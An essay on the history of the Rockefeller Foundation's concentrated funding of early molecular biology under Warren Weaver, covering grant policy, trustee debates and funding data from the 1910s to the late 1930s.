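# The Rockefeller Foundation's concentrated funding of molecular biology under Warren Weaver

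## Background: Rockefeller science funding before 1932 and the case for concentrating money

The Rockefeller Foundation is a private grant-making body in New York, founded in 1913. In the 1930s and 1940s its Natural Sciences Division spent most of its money on bringing instruments and methods from physics and chemistry into biology. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who directed the division from 1932, called the field molecular biology in a 1938 report. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, working in Cambridge, found the double-helix structure of DNA, the molecule that carries heredity. By the mid-1960s biologists had largely deciphered the genetic code, which cells use to translate DNA into proteins, and governments were founding institutes for molecular biology.

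Accounts differ on how far the Rockefeller Foundation's decision to back a narrow programme created molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, a page from an American association of donors, credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". The historian Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, is more measured, reporting that historians give the Foundation a vital part in setting the stage. The question matters to any dominant funder, meaning one whose share of a field's money is large enough that its choices shape what the field studies. AI safety research has such funders today, and they would like to know whether the case can guide their decisions.

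### What the field studies

Molecular biologists study the large molecules in living cells, chiefly proteins and nucleic acids. Proteins are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid, and they carry out most of a cell's functions. The nucleic acids, DNA and RNA, are chains of four kinds of unit called bases. In the simplest case, a gene is a stretch of DNA whose order of bases determines the order of amino acids in a protein.

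By 1930 Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues had linked genes to chromosomes by breeding fruit flies, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) notes, how genes reproduced, mutated and took effect remained unknown. Biologists also did not know what genes were made of, and most who guessed said protein. *A Speculative History of DNA* explains why the guess was reasonable. Chromosomes contain plenty of DNA, but it has only four bases, which biologists thought were probably present in equal proportions. DNA therefore seemed too monotonous to have the many precise effects of genes, while proteins could vary almost without limit. According to *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA*, some researchers held to the protein view until 1950, when Erwin Chargaff reported that the proportions of the bases differ between species.

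Hermann Muller, who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, wrote in 1936 that the geneticist was "helpless" to analyse the gene further, and asked which physicists and chemists would volunteer. By then, Weaver had been paying some physicists and chemists to work on biology for about three years.

### The Rockefeller boards, 1913 to 1928

Before 1928 Rockefeller money reached universities through several separate boards. The General Education Board, incorporated in 1903, worked on American schools and colleges. The Foundation dealt with public health and medical education. The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, created in 1918, began with charities for women and children and moved into the social sciences after 1923. That same year, John D. Rockefeller Jr. funded an International Education Board to work mainly in Europe. The Rockefeller Institute, by contrast, employed its own scientists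 to do medical research in its laboratories.

Wickliffe Rose, a former philosophy professor who had led a campaign against hookworm in the American South, ran both education boards from 1923. His policy was to "make the peaks higher". The boards gave buildings and endowment to universities that were already strong, expecting them to serve as regional models while competition dealt with the weak ones. Kohler (1976), in *The Management of Science*, the standard account of how Weaver's job came about, identifies a second motive, the trustees' fear of seeming to dictate the course of research. Capital gifts let universities decide what their scientists did, and for fellowships the Foundation let committees of the National Research Council, a body of scientists, choose the recipients. In 1916 the Foundation had turned down a request for only $50,000 to distribute as small research grants to individuals.

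The sums were enormous for the time. Kohler counts $45 million for the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it for plant and endowment. Of the $12.2 million that the General Education Board put into the natural sciences in the United States, 98 per cent went to nine institutions, and the board earmarked only 1.1 per cent for research. The International Education Board granted $16 million for the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929; two institutions received 98 per cent of what it spent in the United States. (The medical figures are shakier. Kohler has $28.1 million going to medical schools between 1914 and 1932, which with the other two sums comes to more than his total, while the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The General Education Board* has that board alone giving $94 million to 25 medical schools. They must be counting different things.)

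The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research* lists $2.5 million each from the General Education Board to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of Chicago, $2 million to Princeton and $1 million to Vanderbilt. Rose spread the money more widely in Europe. The center's *The International Education Board, 1923-1938* counts 57 institutions and 603 fellows supported over the board's fifteen years, with 509 of the fellows in the natural sciences. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr received an early grant of $40,000 to enlarge his institute in Copenhagen, and the young Werner Heisenberg went there on one of the board's fellowships.

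### Why the money stopped being enough

In 1909 the General Education Board's $53 million equalled a fifth of the endowments of all American colleges and universities, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Professionalization of College Management*. A board with that much money could hope to reform the whole system, but by the mid-1920s universities had grown too rich for that. *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (Kohler 1978) lists eight private universities with endowments of between $20 million (Princeton, Washington University) and $69 million (Columbia), or about $333 million in total. The big state universities each received yearly appropriations equal to the income on an endowment of $100 million to $200 million. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and the younger Rockefeller's lawyer, wrote to him in 1927 that the boards' sums were now "relatively insignificant" and could affect higher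 education only through its quality.

The boards had partly caused this themselves, since their gifts and standards had helped the universities grow. But the underlying problem was that a foundation with a fixed endowment has a roughly fixed income, so its share of a growing field shrinks every year, however well it chooses what to fund. To keep a large share, it has to pick a smaller field.

The overlap between the Rockefeller boards also caused a good deal of confusion, and universities mistook one board's promises for another's. In the summer of 1926 Edwin Embree, a Foundation officer, was at Cambridge University discussing biology. An officer from the International Education Board was there discussing medicine, another was discussing the natural sciences, and the Memorial had its own representative on the university's staff for the social sciences.

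Fosdick spent much of 1927 trying to divide the work between boards by level of education, but he could not separate research from graduate teaching. In October he met Embree and two other officers, who proposed dividing it by function. Within about two weeks he had a plan to do so, and Kohler thinks the meeting probably gave him the idea. The reorganisation of 1928 made the Foundation a board for "the advancement of knowledge", with an endowment of $225 million and a yearly income of $8 million, and left most general education to the General Education Board. Kohler lists the Foundation's five divisions as natural sciences, medical sciences, social sciences, humanities and medical education; the Foundation's own timeline lists international health instead of medical education.

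Unlike the old boards, the new Foundation meant to fund research rather than teaching, individuals rather than institutions, and agreed projects rather than whatever the recipient chose to do. Rose and his colleague Abraham Flexner saw this as charity for an academic elite and opposed it bitterly. Both retired that year.

Fosdick wanted the Foundation to cover the whole range of learning, and for several years the natural sciences division carried on much as before. Between 1929 and 1932 it spent $11.9 million, 67 per cent of it still on capital. Grants to individuals for research came to $368,000, about 3 per cent. Marine biology and oceanography took 26.5 per cent of the money and the rest of biology 10.5 per cent, with the remainder spread over eight other fields.

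### Four kinds of concentration

Funding can be concentrated in several ways. A funder can support only a few fields, such as genetics alone, or only a few techniques, such as X-rays, whatever the subject. It can give to only a few institutions, or let a few people make the decisions, whatever they choose to fund. Concentration can change in one of these ways without changing in the others, as happened with Rockefeller funding between the 1920s and the 1930s.

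Rose's policy concentrated money in particular institutions much more than Weaver's did. Nine universities and institutes received nearly all of the General Education Board's natural-science money, whereas Weaver had selected 39 projects by the end of 1934, 31 in the United States and eight in Europe. These projects were probably spread across fewer than 39 institutions, since one university could hold several, but the money no longer went to a handful of universities as lump sums.

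Weaver's programme was more concentrated than Rose's by field, though. Rose's boards funded physics, chemistry, mathematics, astronomy and agriculture. After the trustees dropped the earth sciences in 1934, Weaver's division supported physical science mainly where it served biology. His programme was also narrower by technique, at least loosely, because he favoured methods from physics and chemistry, though he backed many different ones. Rose had no such rule.

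Rose had an almost free hand in choosing departments, so in that sense decision-making was highly concentrated, but he left the choice of research to the scientists. Kohler describes how the General Education Board before Rose chose between institutions, Rose chose between departments, and the Foundation's officers in the 1930s chose between projects. At each step the people in New York decided more. Rose deplored the last step as interference with scientific genius, much as Flexner had deplored Rose's choosing between departments as interference with education.

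Weaver moved away from the policy of giving money to a few elite universities, so whatever his programme achieved is poor evidence for that policy.

### Thresholds and returns

Whether it is wise to concentrate money depends on whether each additional dollar achieves more than the one before (increasing returns) or less (diminishing returns). The usual reason to expect increasing returns is critical mass, a level of people, money or equipment below which a line of research achieves little. For example, a laboratory that can pay for only half an instrument can't measure anything with it.

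Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory needs $30,000 a year to produce any results, produces ten at that level, and produces one more for each additional $10,000. A funder with $90,000 would get no results by giving $10,000 to each of nine laboratories, but thirty by giving $30,000 to each of three.

Without a threshold, a laboratory might still produce ten results on $30,000, but with five coming from the first $10,000, three from the second and two from the third. Nine laboratories with $10,000 each would then produce forty-five results, while three with $30,000 each would produce thirty, so the funder should spread the money.

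| How the funder divides $90,000 | Results with the threshold | Results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine laboratories at $10,000 | 0 | 45 |
| Three laboratories at $30,000 | 30 | 30 |
| One laboratory at $90,000 | 16 | 16 |

In the bottom row, giving everything to one laboratory is worse than funding three, even with a threshold, because returns diminish once the laboratory is past it. Critical mass therefore justifies funding one laboratory up to the threshold and then moving on to the next. Making the peaks higher could easily become a policy of funding the strongest place indefinitely, which critical mass doesn't justify.

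Real funders don't have numbers like these, and the threshold for a field may differ from the threshold for a laboratory, because a field also needs jobs and students. Still, Weaver reasoned in roughly this way. Kohler describes his ideal investment as a field with some success behind it and obvious promise, which would neither need large sums before showing results nor already have so much money that more would bring diminishing returns. Biophysics needed too much to meet this standard. In 1938 Weaver called it "still for the most part an orphan subject", which able young physicists hesitated to enter because it offered so few permanent posts. Building it up would have required chairs, laboratories and systematic training, which the Foundation was unwilling to pay for.

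That is hard to reconcile with one popular explanation of the programme's success, that a big funder pushed a whole discipline past critical mass. Biophysics had an obvious threshold of this kind, and Weaver avoided it. If there were increasing returns, they probably came within single laboratories or from single instruments.

### The counterfactual effect

Whether the Foundation created the field depends on the counterfactual effect of its grants, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so even a complete list of what the grants bought would not settle the question. *A Speculative History of DNA* shows how one might reason about a counterfactual for a single scientist. It supposes that Oswald Avery, whose laboratory identified DNA as the material that can transform one type of bacterium into another, had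 died in 1934, and looks for someone who could have replaced him. Two other men had worked on the problem, but neither had tried to identify the material in the 1930s, and both died in the Second World War, so Avery looks hard to replace.

The difference a grant made depends on whether another funder would have paid for the work and whether another scientist would have done it anyway. Before the war, the Foundation was unusually hard to replace as a funder. Government and industry spent more on research than the foundations did, but mostly on work that they designed and carried out themselves. Kohler finds no other major source of funding for individual research in American universities, and reckons that the foundations dominated that role for nearly twenty years. A scientist whom Weaver refused in 1935 therefore had few other places to go. The Foundation's grants could have made a large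 difference, but the shortage of other funders doesn't prove that they did, since good scientists sometimes manage on very little money.

The answer also depends on what the programme is compared with. Kohler suggests several Foundations that might have existed if the quarrels of the 1920s had gone differently, including one that mainly supported medical research and one that paid for graduate and postdoctoral fellowships instead of projects. Weaver's programme looks very important compared with no Rockefeller money at all, but it might look a good deal less important compared with the same money spent on fellowships, because earlier fellowships and buildings had already produced some of the same benefits. The chemist Linus Pauling, whose studies of proteins Weaver would support, was one of the research fellows who gathered at Caltech in the 1920s, when the General Education Board was paying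 to build it up. Without Weaver's programme, he would still have had a good laboratory there.

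## How the programme was chosen and narrowed, 1932 to 1934

The reorganisation of 1928 gave the Foundation a natural sciences division, but nobody had settled what it should fund. The planners considered but rejected a separate division of biology. They kept a division of agriculture and forestry in the plan until the last moment, and Kohler thinks advice from David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, was the deciding factor against it.

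Embree had also started a programme in human biology in the mid-1920s. It covered human genetics, race, brain research and marine biology, and included a large grant to the biologist Raymond Pearl for work on mammalian genetics and racial hybrids. The Foundation ended the programme after the reorganisation. Parts of it were controversial, and Fosdick wanted to develop biology broadly, along with the other natural sciences, rather than build a programme around one problem.

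Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, ran the new division at first. He spent some of its money on X-ray crystallography, a method of finding how atoms are arranged in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays, and Pauling was one of the recipients. After Mason became the Foundation's president, two medical officers looked after the division until September 1930, when Mason persuaded Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, to take over. Spoehr proposed to fund the basic sciences behind agriculture and especially forestry, but he resigned in August 1931 before he could do much about it.

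Spoehr's plan came closest to being a real alternative to Weaver's. If he had stayed, the division might have spent the 1930s funding research on trees and photosynthesis. But he also wanted to study enzymes, vitamins and other active substances in cells, so he would probably have funded some of the biochemistry that Weaver later supported.

### A mathematician to direct biology

Mason looked for a replacement in the physical sciences, asking around at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The organic chemist Arthur Lamb showed some interest but would not give up research altogether. In the autumn of 1931 Mason turned to Weaver, who had been his student and then his colleague at the University of Wisconsin.

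Weaver was 37, with degrees in mathematics and civil engineering. He chaired Wisconsin's mathematics department and had written a textbook on electromagnetism with Mason, but he had no training in biology. In *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Rees (1987) describes him as reluctant to leave a nearly idyllic life in Madison. He agreed to visit the Foundation partly because Mason was the one asking, and partly because he had never been to New York and would not have to pay for the journey.

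Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and urged them to start a long programme of bringing the methods and machines of physics to biological problems. He also said he was the wrong man to run it, but they elected him anyway in January 1932. He accepted partly because he thought he had gone about as far as he could in mathematics. He later wrote that he was a good teacher and organiser but lacked the "strange and wonderful creative spark" of a researcher.

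Kohler hints that another motive was that biology offered useful work to physical scientists of the older kind. Weaver was a classical physicist who had thought quantum mechanics was a passing fad, but by 1932 quantum physics was firmly established in American universities.

Weaver's idea wasn't new. Morgan and his fellow geneticists were already saying that the next big advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene. Embryologists were looking for the chemicals that direct an embryo's growth, and chemists were isolating hormones. Some physicists, Bohr among them, went further than Weaver and hoped for a revolution in biology like the one in quantum physics. Biologists had long tried, on and off, to use physics and chemistry, and knew how hard it was. Weaver was unusual in having money. Rees puts the division's funds at roughly $2 million a year, a large part of all the money available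 to support research in the United States in 1932.

### The plan of autumn 1932

Weaver's first detailed plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered almost all of natural science. It had four major and three minor parts, and Mason removed most of them before the trustees considered the plan in April 1933.

| Part of the plan | Weaver's reason for including it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics and chemistry of vital processes | To bring exact methods to the study of living things | Became the core of the programme |
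| Genetic biology | The same | Mason kept it as part of vital processes |
| Mathematics, physics and chemistry of the earth and atmosphere | They are humanity's physical surroundings | Mason kept it as a marginal interest; the trustees ended it in 1934 |
| Quantitative psychology | To study mind and temperament scientifically | Mason removed it |
| Structure of matter, from atoms to galaxies | It underlies the other physical sciences | Mason removed it |
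| Physical and colloidal chemistry | Colloids, fine particles suspended in another substance, were a fashionable explanation of the special properties of living matter | Mason removed it |
| Probability and statistics | All the sciences use them | Mason removed it |

Weaver favoured biology from the start, but left to himself he would also have funded a good deal of physics. Mason reduced the plan to something close to a single theme, and ruled that a project had to bear directly on the programme, however interesting it was. Mason's role complicates the usual account, which Rees gives, that Weaver went to New York with a programme in experimental biology and the trustees adopted it.

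### Less income and old promises

Mason and the trustees had less to spend than they had expected. According to Kohler, the Foundation's securities yielded 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 but only 4.21 per cent in 1933, a drop of more than a third. The Foundation could not make up the difference by selling securities, because the crash had reduced their price.

It had also promised a great deal of money in better years. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1933) gives a balance of $43.2 million at the end of that year, of which the Foundation had already committed $40.2 million, leaving only $3 million for new grants. The cost of winding up the programmes of the 1920s was due to peak in 1934 and 1935, and it worried the trustees so much that they appointed two committees to estimate it. For a time they also stopped making grants that lasted more than a year.

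In 1933, its first year, the concentrated programme accounted for only about a quarter of the natural sciences division's grants. The division appropriated $807,250, well under half of the roughly $2 million that Rees gives for the time of Weaver's appointment. Vital processes received $211,000 of the 1933 total, or 26 per cent, and the earth sciences $23,300. Another $200,000 went to the National Research Council for fellowships and research aid across the sciences. The largest share, $372,950, went to projects that the officers listed under the "former program". These included a new physiology building in Utrecht, aid for scholars who had lost their posts in Europe, and $35,700 for a research station in the Swiss Alps, mostly to protect it from falling rocks and water. The fellowships that the Foundation ran itself were split similarly, with only 25 of that year's 89 natural science fellows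 in the biological sciences.

Kohler thinks the shortage of money helped Weaver by forcing him to drop earth science and colloid chemistry, which would probably have been distractions. That seems right, although it is easier to see in hindsight. The shortage explains the programme's narrowness much better than its focus on biology, since the Foundation could just as well have kept physics and dropped the rest.

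The Foundation's later account omits the shortage. Dean Rusk, its president, gave four reasons for the choice when he introduced Weaver's retrospect in the *Annual Report 1958* (1958): the life sciences would help people understand themselves, they were close to medicine, they seemed ready for rapid progress, and they received less support than they deserved. All four may have mattered, but Rusk was writing five years after the discovery of the double helix, when the choice looked much more obvious than it had in 1933.

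### Choosing the field first

In 1933 the trustees also approved principles for choosing grants. Until then the Foundation had mainly looked for outstanding scientists and institutions, with some preference for certain fields. Under the new principles, its officers would choose the field first and then look for the leading people and institutions within it. They would continue to give science some general support and would keep a small part of the budget for "unpredictable but unquestionable opportunities", in the words of the programme statement that Rees reprints.

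Weaver set out three tests for choosing a field in his section of the Rockefeller Foundation's report for 1933. The field had to contribute to human welfare in a basic and important way. It had to be developed enough to merit support but undeveloped enough to need it. And the Foundation's money had to be able to bring about progress that "otherwise would not take place within a reasonable time", which allows for grants that only speed up progress that would have happened later.

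Weaver argued that biology qualified because it was where physics and chemistry had been many years earlier. Biologists had finished much of the observing and classifying and were starting to measure. A year later, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1934* (1934), he added that the physical sciences already had enough trained people, facilities and public support to guarantee their progress. Biologists had less, because they had "little or no contact with invention and industry".

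The last claim is doubtful. Weaver's list of topics included endocrinology, the study of hormones, and drug companies were already rushing to sell the sex hormones that chemists had isolated in the early 1930s. The Foundation's own history offers better evidence of neglect. According to Weaver's figures in the Rockefeller Foundation's report for 1958, the Rockefeller boards had given the physical sciences nearly four times as much as biology before 1932. However, he warned that these figures leave out the boards' very large gifts to medicine, some of which paid for laboratory sciences close to biology.

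The three tests also don't explain why Weaver chose biology over the earth sciences. In the 1933 report he argued that meteorology had important practical uses and that scientists had neglected the earth in favour of more spectacular research on atoms and stars. By his account, the Foundation was also well placed to help because the work often had to be international. He cut the earth sciences because he considered biology more urgent. Perhaps it was, but he and Mason made that judgement independently of the tests, and another director could have used the same tests to defend meteorology or Spoehr's forests.

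Weaver later gave the choice a more philosophical basis in an essay first published in 1947. He wrote that physicists before 1900 had mostly studied problems with two variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. They had then learned to handle billions of variables with statistics, which works when the individual parts behave erratically, like millions of balls flying about on a huge billiard table. Living things fall in between, in a category he called "organized complexity". They have a moderate number of parts that all affect one another, so a scientist can neither vary one part while holding the rest constant nor take averages.

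The Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the programme describes the research as examining component parts in order to understand the whole. The essay is largely about how hard that is to do with living things. It describes well why biology is hard, but this is less clearly a reason to bring in physicists. In 1933 Weaver had argued more simply that physicists had powerful methods and biologists needed them.

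### The "new science of Man"

Weaver had to persuade the trustees to support the programme during the Depression. Some people blamed the slump on physical science, saying that technical progress had come too fast, and there was talk of a moratorium on research. Weaver used this criticism to support his case, arguing that if people had learned to control machines faster than themselves, the answer was more biology and psychology.

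In a report of February 1934, Weaver asked the trustees whether people could bring sex under rational control, cure disorders of the glands, and make psychology a tool for everyday use. He also asked whether geneticists could learn enough that "we can hope to breed, in the future, superior men". Together, this work would form "a new science of Man". The Rockefeller Foundation published nearly the same list in its report for 1933, including the hope of breeding superior people. In the foreword, Mason described the aim across the Foundation's divisions as "control through understanding" of human behaviour.

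The eugenic hope apparently did not much affect the grants in Weaver's division at first. The genetics grants in the Rockefeller Foundation's report for 1934 went to a fruit-fly collection on Long Island, a clearing house for maize stocks at Cornell, a mouse laboratory in Maine, and biologists at Amherst College who worked on fruit flies and amphibians. The medical sciences division came closer to eugenics. In 1933 it paid $3,000, under an earlier appropriation, to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Anthropology, Human Heredity and Genetics in Berlin, for research on twins and on the effect of poisons on heredity. Still, Weaver expressed the eugenic hope when he asked for the money, and historians, Lily Kay above all, have disagreed about how much weight to give his words.

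The interest in behaviour affected what Weaver funded in 1933. His largest grant for vital processes, $65,000, went to the National Research Council's Committee for Research in Problems of Sex, which mostly paid for work on hormones and the physiology of reproduction. Pauling received $10,000 for chemistry.

Alan Gregg, who directed the medical sciences, had meanwhile been building a programme in psychiatry and brain research. Weaver had meant vital processes to be the part of his plan that connected with Gregg's. Once Mason had removed nearly everything else, Weaver's programme overlapped with Gregg's in almost every area. Weaver had lost the subjects he knew best, and he relied on Gregg's experience. In December 1933 they presented their programmes to the trustees as a single unit, listing psychobiology (psychiatry and the physiology of the nervous system) first and biophysics and biochemistry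 last.

Gregg and Weaver divided the work by how close each science was to practical use. Gregg took what psychiatrists and doctors could apply, and Weaver took the sciences that needed more basic work first. This helped Weaver because the trustees wanted research that would help people soon, and he could now tell them that his programme would lay the basis for Gregg's. Kohler thinks the arrangement was probably critical, and that a request to support physical science for its own sake would have done no better in 1933 than the earth sciences did. If so, the programme that became molecular biology survived its first two years partly because Weaver could present it as support for psychiatry.

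### The appraisal of 1934

The trustees approved the division's programme in December 1933 without much argument, but at the same meeting they appointed a committee under Fosdick to consider whether the whole Foundation should change course. One trustee, Ernest Hopkins, was "definitely agnostic" about investing in knowledge for the future when civilisation might not survive that long, and wanted to redirect a large part of the money to the study of crime.

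Fosdick wrote the committee's report more or less alone, and Kohler finds no evidence that he ever considered dropping research or closing a division. He did ask for outside opinions on Weaver's programme. Mason nominated a panel of academic biologists, but Fosdick gave the chair to Simon Flexner, perhaps because he knew Flexner disliked what the Foundation was doing. Flexner was director of the Rockefeller Institute, where department heads chose their own research problems.

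Flexner objected mainly that funding distorted scientists' choices. If the Foundation announced a plan, some lines of research would lose out and scientists would move into others to get grants. He suspected that the officers, "captivated by their own notions", had already imposed their ideas on laboratories, and he said he could point to projects that seemed framed more to fit the Foundation's scheme than to be feasible.

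Fosdick conceded most of this in his report. If a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, he wrote, there would be "plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it, and the trustees might choose badly. His remedy was good judgement and constant vigilance, a weak safeguard because the people who needed watching would also be doing the judging.

But it is hard to see how Weaver could have avoided the problem altogether, because he wanted to cause work that would not otherwise happen. In 1936 he counted as the programme's major success certain research and "reorientations of interest" that would not have occurred without it. Flexner saw danger in a foundation paying for such reorientations, so the two men could agree about the effect of the grants and still disagree about whether it was good. Much depends on whether the grants freed scientists to do work they already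 wanted to do, or led them to take it up because the Foundation would pay for it. Outsiders may not be able to tell which happened, and a scientist may not be sure of his own motives.

Flexner also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology and medicine. Kohler records no direct answer from Fosdick, although Fosdick had his own worries. In March 1934 he had invited Weaver to his home and warned him against overselling the programme and backing "bizarre" or "esoteric" projects. Kohler sees an advantage in Weaver being an outsider, because a biologist might have tried to build up his own discipline, while Weaver looked for problems that people from several disciplines could attack. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer Flexner's objection, since an outsider may also find it harder to tell a promising biological claim from a bad one.

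Flexner's remaining point was that physical and chemical methods were general tools and did not amount to a new programme. Fosdick didn't reply to this either. Flexner was right that the idea was old, but whether methods can make a programme is a separate question. A funder who backs a set of methods can support their use in any part of biology where they work, and doesn't have to guess in advance which biological question will matter most. But almost any project that uses an instrument can qualify, so the officers need some other way to turn projects down.

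Henry Dakin, a biochemist with a private laboratory, objected to planning of any kind and asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". Weaver's small reserve for surprises only partly met this request, because Dakin wanted opportunism to be the rule. William Howell, an emeritus professor of physiology at Johns Hopkins University, shared the fear that favoured programmes would damage the independence of science. But he also thought the Foundation had followed scientific fashion too much, and wanted it to set long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them.

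Howell therefore had no quarrel with concentration as such. He wanted few institutions, much as Rose had, and he wanted the scientists in them to lead. Dakin and Flexner objected mainly to having a few officers in New York decide what was worth studying. Fosdick treated all this as a rerun of old arguments. In a letter that November he complained of the panel's "irrelevancies", which he put down to the row between universities and research institutes and the row between planned research and laissez-faire. As far as he was concerned, the Foundation had settled both in 1928. That was a fair description of the Foundation's policy, but it was not a reason to think the policy was right, and Howell's proposal in particular deserved a better answer. (The Foundation could hardly have afforded new endowments in 1934, but Fosdick does not seem to have made that argument.)

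He took Edsall much more seriously. Edsall was by now a trustee, and Fosdick asked for his opinion after the panel had failed to reach a clear conclusion. Edsall supported the programme and believed that physical science would produce important advances in biology and medicine over the next generation. But he found no dependable evidence that large efforts would bring results quickly enough to justify great expense, and expected "a slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that might be of profound importance within a few decades. He was willing to back promising projects even if they were expensive or risky, but not a comprehensive plan that relied on money alone to produce large results. Kohler thinks Edsall chiefly had the work on hormones and sex in mind.

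Edsall's forecast was good. Watson and Crick found the double helix nineteen years later, and most of the miracle cures that people claimed for hormones in the early 1930s did not arrive. Fosdick adopted almost all of Edsall's advice. He wrote that the Foundation should "feel out the area" and keep a healthy scepticism about the programme and each of its parts.

### What the trustees cut and kept

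In December 1934 the trustees forbade larger budgets and large projects. They told the officers to close older, general programmes as fast as the Foundation's obligations and dignity allowed. They reduced fellowships in subjects outside the special programmes, ended grants to scientifically weak institutions, and abolished the "fluid" research funds that universities could spend as they liked. They dropped the earth sciences and asked Weaver to call his programme "experimental biology" instead of "vital processes". The Foundation also stopped supporting astronomy, moved its aid for science teaching in China out of Weaver's division, and redirected its European fellowships from all the sciences to experimental biology.

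The trustees left the policy of concentration unchanged. They even softened Fosdick's warning about the limits of research by deleting a sentence that said the Foundation would not promote research as an end in itself. Weaver took this as permission to concentrate further on basic biology, and Kohler thinks he was right.

The cuts also gave Weaver more power, though apparently nobody intended this. Universities or the National Research Council had picked the recipients of the fluid funds and general fellowships. After the trustees cut those, the Foundation's own officers gave out a larger share of the remaining money, increasingly as medium-sized project grants. This left the division with more management, although Flexner had asked for less.

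Weaver soon no longer needed Gregg's protection. By 1935 he was moving away from psychobiology, as excitement over hormones wore off and the first results came in from biochemistry. Fosdick succeeded Mason as president in 1936 and the next year transferred endocrinology, nutrition and the biology of sex to Gregg, somewhat to Weaver's relief. A week after the trustees approved the transfer, Weaver asked Fosdick to let him fund organic chemistry, along with physical chemistry, which Mason had cut from Weaver's plan five years earlier.

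## How the grants were made and how concentrated they were

By 1935 Weaver and a few colleagues were choosing most of the division's grants themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) lists a staff of four: Weaver, his associate director Frank Blair Hanson, and two assistant directors, Harry Miller and W. E. Tisdale. Kohler estimates that they needed personal contacts in eight disciplines to find good scientists and judge their proposals.

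### From a visit to a grant

A grant usually began with an officer visiting a laboratory. In a later guide for funders, the Rockefeller Foundation counts 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries during the programme's first three years. The officers filled notebooks with what they saw and heard. Weaver's diary for 1935 and 1936 covers interviews, university tours and a European trip that took up most of May 1935, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The division had only 39 projects at the end of 1934, so most of the laboratories they visited can't have had a project grant at that stage.

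The officers also asked other scientists for advice, and Weaver had to learn whose opinions to trust. At first he relied on committees of the National Research Council. One of them, on the effects of radiation on living things, received $75,000 in 1935 and made about 24 grants a year for three years, averaging roughly $1,000 each. As Weaver gained confidence, he looked for applicants himself. He considered asking the council for six more committees, but only to survey fields and suggest names.

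An officer who liked a scientist's work would then discuss with them what the Foundation might support. Kohler writes that Weaver could often influence a project discreetly at this point. Weaver also wanted physicists and chemists who had never worked on biology, and some of them needed persuading. The officer who encouraged a line of research later decided whether to recommend funding it, so a scientist could hardly treat the officer's suggestions as optional. Flexner had complained of much the same thing in 1934.

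The trustees had to approve the larger grants, but they could do little to check the officers' choices. Most of them knew law or business, and in the early years they received little explanation in advance, so they could not tell whether the proposals were the best available. Fosdick improved matters after he became president in 1936, and Weaver took every opportunity to explain his plans. Even so, the trustees mainly influenced budgets and general policy, while the officers chose the scientists.

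The typical project grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, or $20,000 in all. It paid for things like research assistants, equipment and supplies, while the university covered overheads. Most projects applied a physical technique to a biological problem, often with scientists from several disciplines. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1935* (1935) describes a larger grant of this kind, $54,000 to the University of Copenhagen for joint work by Bohr, the physiologist August Krogh and the chemist Georg von Hevesy.

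A well-chosen project could cost the Foundation little when someone else had already paid for the expensive equipment. Physicists at the University of Rochester had built a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles, for their own research. It could also make radioactive atoms, which biologists use to follow a substance through the body. In 1938 the Foundation gave $35,000 over three years for the extra assistants and supplies needed to run the machine at night for biologists and doctors. Seven other departments were soon using the atoms.

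If the work went well, the scientist could expect more money for longer. The Foundation had supported William Astbury's X-ray studies of proteins at Leeds since 1934, and in 1938 it gave him $51,000 for another five years. When the chemist Ian Heilbron moved from Manchester to London, the Foundation continued to support him with a seven-year grant. Eight of the research grants in the report for 1938 ran for five or seven years and provided between $5,000 and $15,000 a year. In practice, the three-year grant often served as a trial, after which the officers could commit for longer to someone whose work they knew.

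### The instruments it displaced

Weaver had hoped to rely mainly on grants to institutions, along with fellowships and small grants. The shortage of money in 1933 and 1934 forced him to suspend the institutional grants and many of the small ones. Project grants, which began as a provisional compromise, became his favourite kind of grant.

| Kind of grant | Usual size | Who chose the research | Drawback for the Foundation |
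|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment or building | Up to several million dollars | The university | It used up capital and gave the officers no further say |
| Block grant | Varied | A university committee | It left the officers no direct control |
| Grant-in-aid | $100 to $1,000 | An individual scientist, often a former fellow | It was hard to administer and looked like scattering money |
| Project grant | About $20,000 over three years | The scientist, with an officer's guidance | It required expert staff |

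Project grants also suited the trustees because they were large enough to avoid the charge of scattering money without looking extravagant.

It never entirely replaced the other forms of funding. In November 1936 Weaver told Tisdale that the lean years were ending and urged him to look for larger institutional grants. The Foundation went on to make two large gifts of the kind Rose had favoured. In 1938 it promised the University of Chicago $1.5 million towards an endowment for biology, on condition that the university raised its own share. The next year it gave Johns Hopkins University $500,000 for the same purpose, according to *1939 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013), a reposted summary of that year's grants.

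### Officers and peer review

The government agencies that later dominated American science funding mostly use peer review, in which other scientists in the field judge written proposals and staff largely follow their advice. Kohler thinks the directors of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health had opportunities like Weaver's in theory, but in practice peer review and the agencies' size limited their discretion.

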